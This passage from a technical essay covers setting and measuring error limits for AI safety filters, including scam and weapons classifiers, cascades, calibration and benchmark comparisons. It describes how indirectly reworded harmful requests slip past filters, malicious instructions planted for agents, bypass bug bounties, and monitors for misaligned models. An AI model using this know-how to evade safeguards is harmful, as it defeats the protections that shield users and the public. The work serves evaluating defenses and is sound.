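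Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests, and that it doesn't cover a well-funded state laboratory. The approach is useful because the developer has to write down the assumptions, so other people can dispute them.

The false-block limit for weapons should also be set as a share of chemistry questions rather than of all traffic. A limit of 0.1% of all traffic would allow 10,000 wrongful blocks a day. If they all fell on the 100,000 chemistry questions the service might get each day, one chemistry question in ten would fail. The company may decide that stopping nerve agents justifies this, but it should know the failure rate for chemistry questions when it decides.

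A 5% miss limit is needlessly strict for mild profanity. If 1,000 exchanges a day break a rule against swearing and 300 get through, a few people are annoyed. Cutting misses to 50 could mean blocking thousands of people who quote a song lyric or ask what a word means. Limits of 30% for misses and 0.01% for false blocks would let those 300 exchanges through but block about 1,000 permitted exchanges instead of 10,000. Most users would probably prefer those limits.

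### Fixing the limits before the test

In 2023 the UK government recommended that AI companies specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a company from choosing it to fit the test result. If the chat service tested its filter first, found a miss rate of 9%, and then set a limit of 10%, the filter would pass, as would any filter whose limit was set this way. But 90 scam exchanges would get through each day, and the fraud team can follow up only 50.

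The company has to fix every part of the requirement and the number of test attempts, not just the 5% figure. The filter with a true miss rate of 6% had a one-in-three chance of scoring 5% or better in a single test. If the team may retest on fresh samples and report the best result, three attempts raise that chance to about 70%. The team might also reclassify borderline scams as permitted, drop the language in which the filter performs worst, or count sessions instead of exchanges. Each of these changes could be reasonable on its own, but it would alter what the 5% figure measures.

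Vague standards allow the same thing without any change in wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, faults one for listing only "potential" tests of its safeguards against misaligned models and not saying what evidence would be enough. One of those tests is whether monitors detect harmful behaviour with "a high recall rate". If the monitors catch 85% of it, a team that wants to launch can call that high.

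xAI has moved from a number to a judgement. The June 2026 version of its framework, xAI (2026), no longer contains the 1-in-20 limit. It refers to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". There is something to be said for this, since a number from a poor test can mislead and no rule anticipates everything. But an outsider can no longer say which test result would stop a release.

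A company can also make a commitment that doesn't specify an error rate. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for bypasses. It set a deadline and said it would judge success by a report comparing the two sets of findings. The test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves plenty of room for opinion. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which records that the company declared the goal met in October, preserves the original wording, so readers can at least check the result against the promise.

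A team needs some idea of what filters can do before it can choose sensible limits. It can run a pilot, set the limits, and then run the real test on data that wasn't used in the pilot. If the pilot shows that no available filter can meet a limit derived from the harm, the company can add other safeguards, narrow the feature, or have the person with the power to waive the limit accept the extra harm in writing. It is fine to change a limit because the estimate of harm was wrong, but changing it because the filter fell short defeats the purpose of having one.

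### Can harm have a price?

Many people will balk at this arithmetic because it requires deciding how many blocked fundraising letters equal one pensioner losing her savings. The decision is worse for weapons. If novices make ten attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and the assistant raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 1.1%, then it adds ten expected deaths a year, and someone has to decide whether T is above or below ten.

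Freese (2026) argues in *The Threshold Problem* that choosing a threshold is a political decision, even if it looks mathematical. The people who would be harmed usually don't choose the threshold, and those who do may have billions invested in going ahead.

The usual reply is that a company weighs one kind of harm against another whether or not it writes the weights down. In the earlier case, lowering the filter's threshold would stop 30 more scam exchanges a day but wrongly block about 20,000 more permitted ones. A company that lowers the threshold treats one scam exchange as at least as bad as about 670 wrongful blocks, and a company that leaves it alone treats the scam exchange as less bad. Switching the filter off, or closing the service, also trades one group's losses against another's.

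That reply seems right, but it shows only that the company can't avoid the trade-off, not that it has struck the right balance or is the right body to strike it. In many products the implicit balance isn't even a considered judgement, because an engineer accepted a default setting and nobody looked at it again. Writing the limits down doesn't answer Freese's objection, but it gives users, regulators and the people at risk something specific to challenge.

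## Building the test and measuring error rates

The company needs two sets of test items to check the chat service's two limits, because a random sample of traffic contains too few violations to measure the miss rate. At one violation in 10,000 exchanges, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one scam. The company therefore takes a random sample of its traffic to measure false blocks and collects scams separately to measure misses. Scams will make up far more of the test than of real traffic, but neither rate depends on that proportion.

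### Permitted exchanges

The random sample should cover everything people use the service for, including long conversations, code and uploaded files, over at least a full week. If an older filter is running, the sample has to include the exchanges it blocked. Leaving them out would remove the honest exchanges that look most like scams and make the new filter's measured false-block rate too low. Taking only one exchange from each user also helps, because 500 requests from one novelist who writes about con artists are closer to one piece of evidence than to 500.

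A random sample contains few hard cases, so the company also needs near-misses, permitted items that resemble violations. For the scam rule, these might be a bank's warning that quotes a fraudulent text message, or an honest charity appeal with an urgent deadline. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built such items in pairs. A language model wrote a message that broke a particular rule, and a second prompt turned it into a harmless message on the same topic, so a filter that reacts only to the topic will block both.

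Surface wording misleads filters into flagging harmless text and allowing harmful text. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), three established filter models flagged harmless text more often the more words typical of attacks it contained. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a model allowed a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, probably because the statement contains no slur.

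Near-miss results should stay separate from the random-sample results. If one exchange in 200 is a near-miss and the filter blocks 10% of them, it blocks one honest charity appeal in ten but adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall false-block rate, half of what the company allows.

### Violations

Scams for the test can come from complaints, past investigations and samples of live traffic, or people and models can write new ones. The scams the old filter caught are the worst source, because a new filter that imitates the old one would score perfectly on them and still miss every scam the old one missed.

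Another problem is that many test violations are requests the model would refuse anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness without changing what they asked for. The open model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect ones. Karne then gave every filter the same false-block rate by setting each to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless real chats. Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Four text filters caught between 4% and 55% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

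Gemma refused some requests when they were phrased bluntly but answered them when they were phrased indirectly. For 86% of these requests, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer, which suggests that most were not just milder requests that the model was right to answer.

If a test set is full of blunt requests, most of the filter's catches will therefore be requests that the model would have refused anyway. The chat service should send each collected scam request to its model with the filter off, and report a separate miss rate for the requests that the model answers. Karne's result also gives less reason to expect the model to refuse what the filter misses, since both tended to fail on the same softly worded requests.

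Miss rates also vary by category. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open filter models. Qwen Guard, which caught the most harmful content, missed 1.9% of violent content and 27.4% of threats. A test made up mostly of violent content would have given it an excellent overall score. The chat service should report separate miss rates for romance scams, fake invoices and investment frauds, then weight each rate by that category's share of real scams to get the overall figure.

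Languages need the same treatment, with test items that people originally wrote in each language. A translated American invoice scam may look nothing like the mobile-money frauds that Swahili speakers encounter.

Even a well-collected set of violations only shows how the filter handles the kinds of scam the company has already seen. To find out what a determined attacker can do, the company needs an adaptive test, in which testers adjust their attacks to the particular filter.

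### Keeping the test out of training

If engineers used an item to train a filter, write its instructions or choose its threshold, the filter's score on that item doesn't show how well it will handle new items.

Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies matter too, because scammers reuse templates. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) dropped any test prompt that matched a reference prompt exactly or shared its first 200 characters. This check would miss a reused template with a new opening line. It is safer to put all messages from one scam campaign on the same side of the split, or to train on messages up to a certain date and test on later ones.

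A test set also becomes less reliable for measuring error rates once engineers have read through the misses and fixed them, because the system has then been tuned to that set. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a Russian and English filter whose developers set aside a confirmation set before they began and ran it once, on the finished release. The paper also reports that the filter scored highest of 15 models on a Russian robustness set, but the developers wrote that set and used it during development, so the result deserves less weight.

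### Labels and their errors

To decide which items are violations, three reviewers commonly apply the written policy independently, without seeing the filter's decision. The majority decides clear cases, and a policy expert settles the doubtful ones, a step called adjudication. The expert also records the reasons, which helps later reviewers decide similar cases the same way.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label most of its samples. Policy experts first label a "gold set" of reference items. Pinterest then compares the model's measurements with majority votes of three human reviewers, and uses the model for a policy only if the differences fall within set tolerances. A majority of three reviewers gave measurably different results from a single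 reviewer, so the human standard itself depends on how many people review each item.

A small share of wrong labels can make a low error rate impossible to measure. Suppose the limit for wrongly blocking honest exchanges is 0.1%, and a test set holds 10,000 exchanges labelled "permitted". If 1% of those labels are wrong, 100 of the exchanges are really scams. A filter that catches 95% of scams and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest exchanges will block 95 scams and about ten honest exchanges. All 105 count as false blocks, so the measured rate is 1.05%, about ten times the limit. Even a perfect filter would score 1%, worse than the zero scored by a filter that blocked nothing, so this test set cannot show whether a filter meets the limit.

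This problem mainly affects curated and public test sets. In a random sample of the chat service's own traffic, only about one exchange in 10,000 is a scam, so even if reviewers labelled every exchange "permitted", the mislabelled scams would add at most about 0.01 percentage points.

Because violations are rare, reviewers also have less labelling to do. They can judge only the exchanges that the filter blocks, mixed with some that it allows so that they can't guess its decision. A filter at the limit would block about 19 exchanges in a sample of 17,000, few enough for three reviewers and an expert to examine each closely.

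Wrong labels also distort the miss rate. If 5% of the messages labelled as scams are actually honest, a perfect filter will appear to miss 5% of scams. Rechecking every miss removes most of this error, but rechecking only the misses biases the result in the filter's favour. Some of its catches will also be honest messages mislabelled as scams, and these count as correct until someone removes them.

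### How many items the test needs

If the filter misses 10 scams out of 200, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could well be higher or lower. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 10 misses in 200 items, the interval is 2.7% to 9.0%. The Claude Code filter missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, which gives an interval of 9% to 30%.

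The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down when there are no errors, because it gives a range from zero to zero. The Wilson interval still gives a sensible upper limit. Ray ran an agent through 560 simulated office tasks containing planted malicious instructions, with no filter in place, and none of the attacks succeeded. The Wilson interval for the true success rate of such attacks is zero to 0.7%.

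When a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 5%, the tester needs to test 60 violations without an error by this rule, or 59 by the exact calculation.

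The company should choose its statistical method before the test, because the methods give slightly different results. If the system catches all 59 of 59 violations, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of just under 5% on the miss rate, and the Wilson interval gives 6.1%. Most of the gap arises because the Wilson interval is two-sided, so it allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above the upper limit, while the exact calculation allows 5%.

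A test with 59 violations is cheap, but it fails most good filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 2%, well inside the limit, gets through 59 violations without a miss only 30% of the time. A longer test can allow a few misses and still give the same protection against a bad filter:

| Test | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence | A good filter's true error rate | Its chance of passing |
|---|---|---:|---:|
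| 59 violations, no misses | Miss rate under 5% | 2% | 30% |
| 153 violations, at most 3 misses | Miss rate under 5% | 2% | 63% |
| 311 violations, at most 9 misses | Miss rate under 5% | 2% | 90% |
| 2,995 permitted items, no false blocks | False-block rate under 0.1% | 0.05% | 22% |
| 17,000 permitted items, at most 10 false blocks | False-block rate under 0.1% | 0.05% | 76% |

Running the longer test at the start is better, because a team whose good filter fails the short test will want to retest, and retesting gives bad filters more chances to pass.

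The chat service has a harder task because its limits must hold in each of ten languages. If the filter misses 2% of scams in every language, it has about a 1% chance of passing the 153-item test in all ten. With 311 items per language, the chance rises to about 35%. The company needs still larger test sets or a filter with error rates well below the limits. In Swahili, with ten scams a day, collecting 311 would take a month even if reviewers found every one.

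All these figures assume that the items are independent. Ten versions of one scam template are not ten independent trials, since a filter that misses one will probably miss the rest. Karne therefore treated the three wordings of each request as a single unit when calculating intervals. The chat service can treat each campaign as a single unit in the same way.

### Why most blocks can still be wrong

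A filter can pass both tests and still have a precision of only 8.7%, as in the chat service's daily table. That figure follows from the two error rates and the prevalence:

precision = π(1 − m) ÷ [ π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f ]

In this formula π is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. For the chat service, π(1 − m) is 0.0001 × 0.95, or 0.000095, and (1 − π)f is 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 8.7%.

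The false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of the present limit, for half of all blocks to be correct at the same miss rate. Showing that would require testing roughly 31,500 permitted items with no false blocks.

The company may know the prevalence only roughly, and if scams are half as common as it thinks, precision drops to 4.5%. Once a filter is running, the company can measure its precision directly by reviewing a random sample of what it blocks.

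### Finding misses in live traffic

In live traffic, misses are much harder to measure than false blocks. If the filter just meets its limits, it misses 50 scams a day among nearly ten million allowed exchanges, or about one in 200,000. Reviewers would have to read two million randomly chosen exchanges to find about ten missed scams.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that confirmed user reports put only an upper limit on recall. If the filter correctly blocks 950 scams and users report 20 others that turn out to be real, recall is at most 950 ÷ 970, or about 98%. The true figure could be far lower, especially on a chat service, where the person who asked for the scam message has no reason to report it. The limit holds only if the 950 includes all the scams that other safeguards removed.

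The better method is to look hardest where misses are most likely. Most filters give each exchange a score, so the company can review a large share of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold and a small share of the rest. It then corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each scam it finds as 1/q scams, where q was the chance of selecting that exchange. If reviewers had a one-in-20 chance of seeing an exchange, a scam found there stands for 20. An invented day's results might look like this:

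| Score | Allowed exchanges | Share reviewed | Scams found | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Middling | 95,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Low | 9,889,051 | 1 in 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 52 misses. With 950 correct blocks, that gives a miss rate of 52 ÷ 1,002, or 5.2%, from about 12,200 reviews.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million news-site comments. They built a crude keyword filter that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best sampling schemes needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate the filter's misses. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by both risk score and number of views yielded 6 to 11 times as many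 violations per label as sampling by views alone.

With this method, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights undo the uneven sampling. The same sample can also be used for many breakdowns, such as by country or by the age of the content.

Favoring high-scoring items too heavily when sampling can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did, because a few of the violations found then carried very large weights. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a similar estimate for a system that passes low-risk content automatically. It caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it.

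The bottom row of the chat service's table leaves the most uncertainty about missed scams. Reviewers read about 4,900 low-scoring exchanges and found no scams, but by the rule of three, up to 0.06% of that group could be scams. That is up to about 6,000 missed scams a day, far more than the 950 caught. The filter gives these scams low scores, so reviewers can't use the scores to find them. To show that the group contains fewer than 50 scams a day, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 of its exchanges and find none. Meta also samples some parts of its platforms more heavily than others, and it warns that measuring rare violations requires very large samples.

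A language model can label that many. Pinterest's system handles more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. But when violations are rare, the labelling model's own false alarms swamp them. If it recognises a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of permitted items, then

measured prevalence = rπ + f(1 − π)

With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the chat service would measure a prevalence of 0.109% when the true figure is 0.01%. Dobi and colleagues give the standard correction: subtract f from the measured prevalence and divide by r − f. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) also describes using a human-checked sample to estimate these error rates. But when violations are this rare, a small error in f can change the corrected figure a lot. If the company believed f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected prevalence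 would be 0.021%, about twice the true value.

Having people check everything the labelling model flags is safer. In 600,000 low-scoring exchanges, that would be about 600 false alarms plus any real scams, which a small team could read in a few days. The labelling model may still miss the same scams as the filter. Karne tested 21 pairs of filters and found that in 15 of them, both filters missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Pinterest therefore also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, including items the model labelled harmless.

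### What public benchmarks leave open

All this work is expensive, so a company that buys a filter may hope to rely on published scores. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI products, noted in a study with NVIDIA that filter models have no common standard for evaluation, and the published results support this.

The comparison by Harsh and colleagues covers 79,331 items. Qwen Guard had the best recall, at 84%, which means it missed 16% of unsafe items. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%, and a small hate-speech classifier missed 84%. These rates depend heavily on choices in the test.

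Qwen Guard sorts items into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the researchers chose to count "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model's recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth instead of first.

The choice of safe items mattered at least as much. They all came from one collection, in which a text was labelled safe if an automated toxicity scorer gave it 0.5 or less. About four in five scored above 0.3, so most were borderline. Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of the safe items. That rate would mean blocking some 4.6 million honest exchanges a day on the chat service, but it shows little about ordinary traffic because the sample was mostly borderline text. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a larger version of the same filter caught 94.9% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

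Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content. A filter that blocked everything would top that ranking. It would also beat eight of the 14 models on F1, a common score that combines recall and precision, because more than half the test items are unsafe.

A model can even look too lenient on one benchmark and too strict on another. Google's ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 models but missed 55% of unsafe items. In *TRACE* (2026), which tests filters on the reasoning and answers of AI models, the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision, which suggests they flagged too many safe items.

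Llama Guard 3 appears in several studies, and the share of violations it caught ranges from under a tenth to nearly all:

| Test | Violations caught |
|---|---:|
| Bluntly worded harmful requests (Karne) | 94% |
| Curated set of forbidden agent actions (Ray) | 85% |
| Cybersecurity rules (Kang and colleagues) | 70% |
| Mixed public benchmarks (*Safety-Flag*) | 66% |
| Malicious instructions planted for an agent (Ray) | 54% |
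| The blunt requests reworded indirectly (Karne) | 15% |
| Rules on computer code (Kang and colleagues) | 8% |

Some of these figures are rough. The 54%, for example, is 19 of 35 instructions, with a Wilson interval of 38% to 70%. The false-block rates also differ, at 1% of real chats in Karne's tests and about 10% of permitted items in Ray's. Still, chance and threshold differences can't plausibly explain the gap between 8% and 94%. Ray argues convincingly that the drop from 85% to 54% occurs because a filter built to recognise harmful content carries over only partly to rules about what an agent may do.

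Kang and colleagues found similar gaps in most of the 19 filters they tested against rules from eight fields, including finance, law and education. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian model caught 90% of violations of the cybersecurity rules but 55% of violations of the rules for code. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught 13% of violations in the messaging part of the test and none in finance. Language models wrote the test items from published rules, so the items may not resemble what people send. The results still show that a filter with a good general score can be nearly useless for a rule outside the categories it was built for. A buyer with a scam rule can use public scores to shorten the list of candidates, but then has to test the remaining filters on scams.

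Public tests are more useful as a source of ideas about what to check. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 184,000 items in text, images, audio and video, and tested 15 models as filters. To see whether the models reacted to wording alone, they paired stock phrases from known attacks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in an image, with harmless pictures, recordings and videos. On average, the models wrongly flagged 46% of the items with images, 39% with video and 29% with audio. The pairings were random and often odd, so real users would trigger fewer false blocks, but the best model flagged only 2% to 8% of the same items.

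In another check, Wang and colleagues replaced harmful material with blank images, silence or meaningless text. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged at least 99% of the text, image and audio replacements. It had scored fairly well at catching harmful content, apparently because it flagged nearly everything. The chat service could run the same check on its own filter in a few minutes, before paying anyone to label a test set.

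## Setting the threshold and combining filters

To compare filters fairly, a tester sets each one to the same false-block rate and counts the violations it catches. Researchers call this measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For the chat service, the tester would score 100,000 permitted exchanges and place the threshold just below the 100 highest scores, which makes the false-block rate 0.1%. The tester would then count how many of the test scams score above that threshold.

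A threshold set using other text may be wrong for the service's own traffic. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set several safeguards to block 1% of one collection of harmless instructions and found that the same thresholds did not keep the rate at 1% on other harmless text.

### What accuracy and F1 hide

Most published comparisons rank filters by accuracy or by F1, which equals 2PR ÷ (P + R) for precision P and recall R. Like precision, both measures depend on the share of violations in the test set. A filter that just meets the chat service's limits has an F1 of 0.97 when half the test items are violations, but 0.16 on live traffic. A filter that catches 99% of violations but blocks 5% of permitted items would also score 0.97 on the same test set. On live traffic, it would block about 500,000 permitted exchanges a day, compared with 10,000 for the first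 filter.

Two filters with nearly the same F1 can also catch very different shares of violations at a low false-block rate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a small model that reads a text once and returns a label, and compared it with GuardReasoner-1B, which is three times the size and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. LeanGuard's F1 was 0.83 and GuardReasoner-1B's was 0.82, but at a 1% false-block rate LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violations and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%.

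The likely cause is that written reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1. If a filter gives many harmless items the same near-certain score as real violations, no threshold can separate them. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

The two models also differ in design and initial training, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the worse result. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it tests, with and without written reasoning, a safety classifier built on one base model. Reasoning raised the classifier's accuracy but cut its recall at a 1% false-block rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. In one example, a model's estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

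The effect isn't universal. In a test of spotting unsupported answers to questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised one model's recall at the 1% rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging its scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%. A company that prefers a reasoning filter because it explains its decisions should check the filter's recall at the company's own limit before choosing it.

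Recall also depends on how the tester obtains the score. Chegini and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe", and also tried asking the model to state its confidence out of 100. For one model answering without reasoning, recall at the 1% rate was 30.6% using the probability and 10.0% using stated confidence. Stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, so the tester can't adjust the threshold finely.

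*ExpGuard* (2026), a study of filters for specialised fields such as finance and health care, reports recall at false-block rates of 1% and 5%. Even a 1% rate would cause 100,000 wrongful blocks a day in the chat service, ten times the limit, so the service must itself measure recall at a false-block rate of 0.1%.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

One way to set a threshold is to cap false blocks and catch as many violations as the cap allows. *Constitutional Classifiers* did this for a pair of filters against chemical-weapons requests, one on the input and one on the output. It tested many combinations of the two thresholds and, among those within its caps, chose the one that caught the most attacks in a test set. One cap limited extra refusals to 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use.

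The alternative is to put a cost on each error. Let p be the probability that an exchange is a violation, C_miss the cost of letting a violation through, and C_block the cost of blocking a permitted exchange. Allowing the exchange has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

If the company judges a miss to be 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The filter should therefore block an exchange even when it is 99% likely to be innocent.

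By this rule, a company that uses a ratio of 200 should not lower the threshold if that would stop 30 more scams but block about 20,000 more legitimate exchanges, because only about 0.15% of the extra exchanges blocked would be scams. The filter's overall precision of 8.7% is the wrong figure for this decision because it includes obvious scams that the filter would block at either threshold.

A harsher response needs a higher threshold. If the company considers a wrongful ban five times as bad as a missed scam, it should ban only when the probability of a scam exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

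A company can also choose between filters by comparing their total errors, weighted by severity. If each miss counts as 200 wrongful blocks, a filter that just meets the chat service's limits has a daily total of 9,999 + 200 × 50, or about 20,000. With no filter, the total is 200,000. *Safety-Flag* applies a similar formula to six general-purpose models and finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it raises the fewest false alarms. The model still flagged 9.8% of harmless test items and missed 54% of harmful ones. At those rates, the chat service's total would be about 1.1 million a day, more than five times the total with no filter. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than a benchmark, so the real total would be lower, but any such comparison should include the option of having no filter.

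### Checking that scores are probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 0.5% of the exchanges scored at 0.5% are violations. A cap on false blocks requires only that the scores rank exchanges well by how likely they are to be violations.

To check calibration, a tester sorts items into bands by the filter's confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct decisions. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

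ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of items in band b and N is the total. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a filter that checks a model's answers along with any image. Temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a constant T fitted on separate items, reduced the error to 1.5%. *Safety-Flag* found that all six general-purpose models it tested were overconfident, with fitted T from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, a score of 99% becomes about 62%.

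Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of those models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of their decisions. But good calibration doesn't make a filter accurate. A filter that gave every exchange a score of 0.01%, the prevalence on the chat service, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't tell violations from other exchanges.

A low average error can also hide a large error at the threshold. An error of 1.5 percentage points is small for a score of 60%, but it is three times the chat service's threshold of 0.5%, so the service should check calibration near the threshold. If the scores there are well calibrated, reviewers who read 2,000 exchanges scored at about 0.5% should find about ten scams. If they find ten, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share would still run from 0.27% to 0.92%.

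Scores fitted on a test set that is half violations need another correction, because violations are much rarer in live traffic. The odds that a random exchange is a violation are 1 to 1 in the test set but 1 to 9,999 on the chat service, so the service has to divide the odds implied by each score by 9,999. A score of 98% means odds of about 50 to 1 in the test set but about 1 to 200 in live traffic, or 0.5%. The service should block exchanges that score above 98% on the filter's original scale. This correction assumes that the scams and honest exchanges in the test resemble the live ones, which is doubtful if the test contains many deliberately hard cases.

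### Referring doubtful cases

A filter can also decide only the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a person or a better model. When ResponseGuard referred the least confident half of its cases, the error rate on the cases it kept fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% for text and from 20.1% to 8.4% for images.

The referred half must have had an error rate of about 29%, so the filter's confidence helped predict its errors. Other filters are worse at this. In *Safety-Flag*, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% on all cases to 8.4% on those left after half were referred, but OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32% to about 25%. Referring uncertain cases doesn't help with violations that a filter allows with high confidence.

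The gain also depends on what happens to the referred cases. Half of the chat service's traffic is five million exchanges a day, far too many for human reviewers. The company has to refer a much smaller share, and it can choose which ones by comparing costs. Suppose a review always reaches the right answer and costs a fifth as much as a wrongful block, while a miss still costs 200 times as much as a wrongful block. The cheapest choice is then to allow an exchange when p is below 0.1%, block it when p is above 80%, and send it for review in between.

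Kramár and colleagues describe a system like this for Gemini, with a probe, two thresholds and a more expensive classifier. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the classifier, which raises the cost.

### How a cascade works

A chatbot's user can't wait for a human reviewer, so a cascade refers suspicious exchanges to a slower model. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons works in three steps:

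1. A probe scores every exchange from the activations of the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as that model writes its answer. The score is a running average, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it.
2. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the log-odds from both models, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses the exchange if the result is too high. It refused 0.05% of traffic.

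Suppose the probe outputs an 88% chance of harm (log-odds of 2) and the classifier outputs 2% (log-odds of −4). The combined log-odds are 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score. At the same rates, the chat service's probe would escalate 550,000 exchanges a day, and the system would refuse 5,000 of them and let more than 99% through.

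Most of the compute savings come from replacing the first-stage language model with a probe. In an earlier cascade, that model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage. Taking one second-stage run as 1 unit, the first stage used 0.33 units per exchange because it ran on everything, and running the second stage on about 10% of traffic added 0.10. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total. A probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all that remains is the second stage running on 5.5% of traffic, or 0.055 units per exchange. That is about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

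| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the new filters add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The first published version added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.8%, so the two accounts roughly agree.

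The announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure is the share of queries flagged, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the refused queries were harmless.

Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87% compared with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*. That figure was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It applied to filters trained only on chemical-weapons rules. Filters built by the same method for a different set of rules had a rate of about 1.74%, which shows how much the policy affects the figure.

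Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.073% in the table in the first week after deploying a later version of the separate-filter design, which covered all four kinds of weapon. Against that baseline, the final system cut refusals by about 32%, though it refused slightly more traffic than the two systems in between. The large, well-supported gain is in cost. The 87% figure reflects changes in the rules, thresholds and measurement method as well as the new design.

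The second stage of a cascade never examines violations that the first stage lets through, and the refusal rate doesn't show these misses. Suppose the chat service's first stage misses 3% of scams and its second stage misses 3% of those it receives. The cascade then misses 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% limit even though each stage alone would meet it. This is why the first stage needs a low threshold, and why the careful second check in Claude Code reduced false blocks but increased misses.

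### Why a second filter adds less than expected

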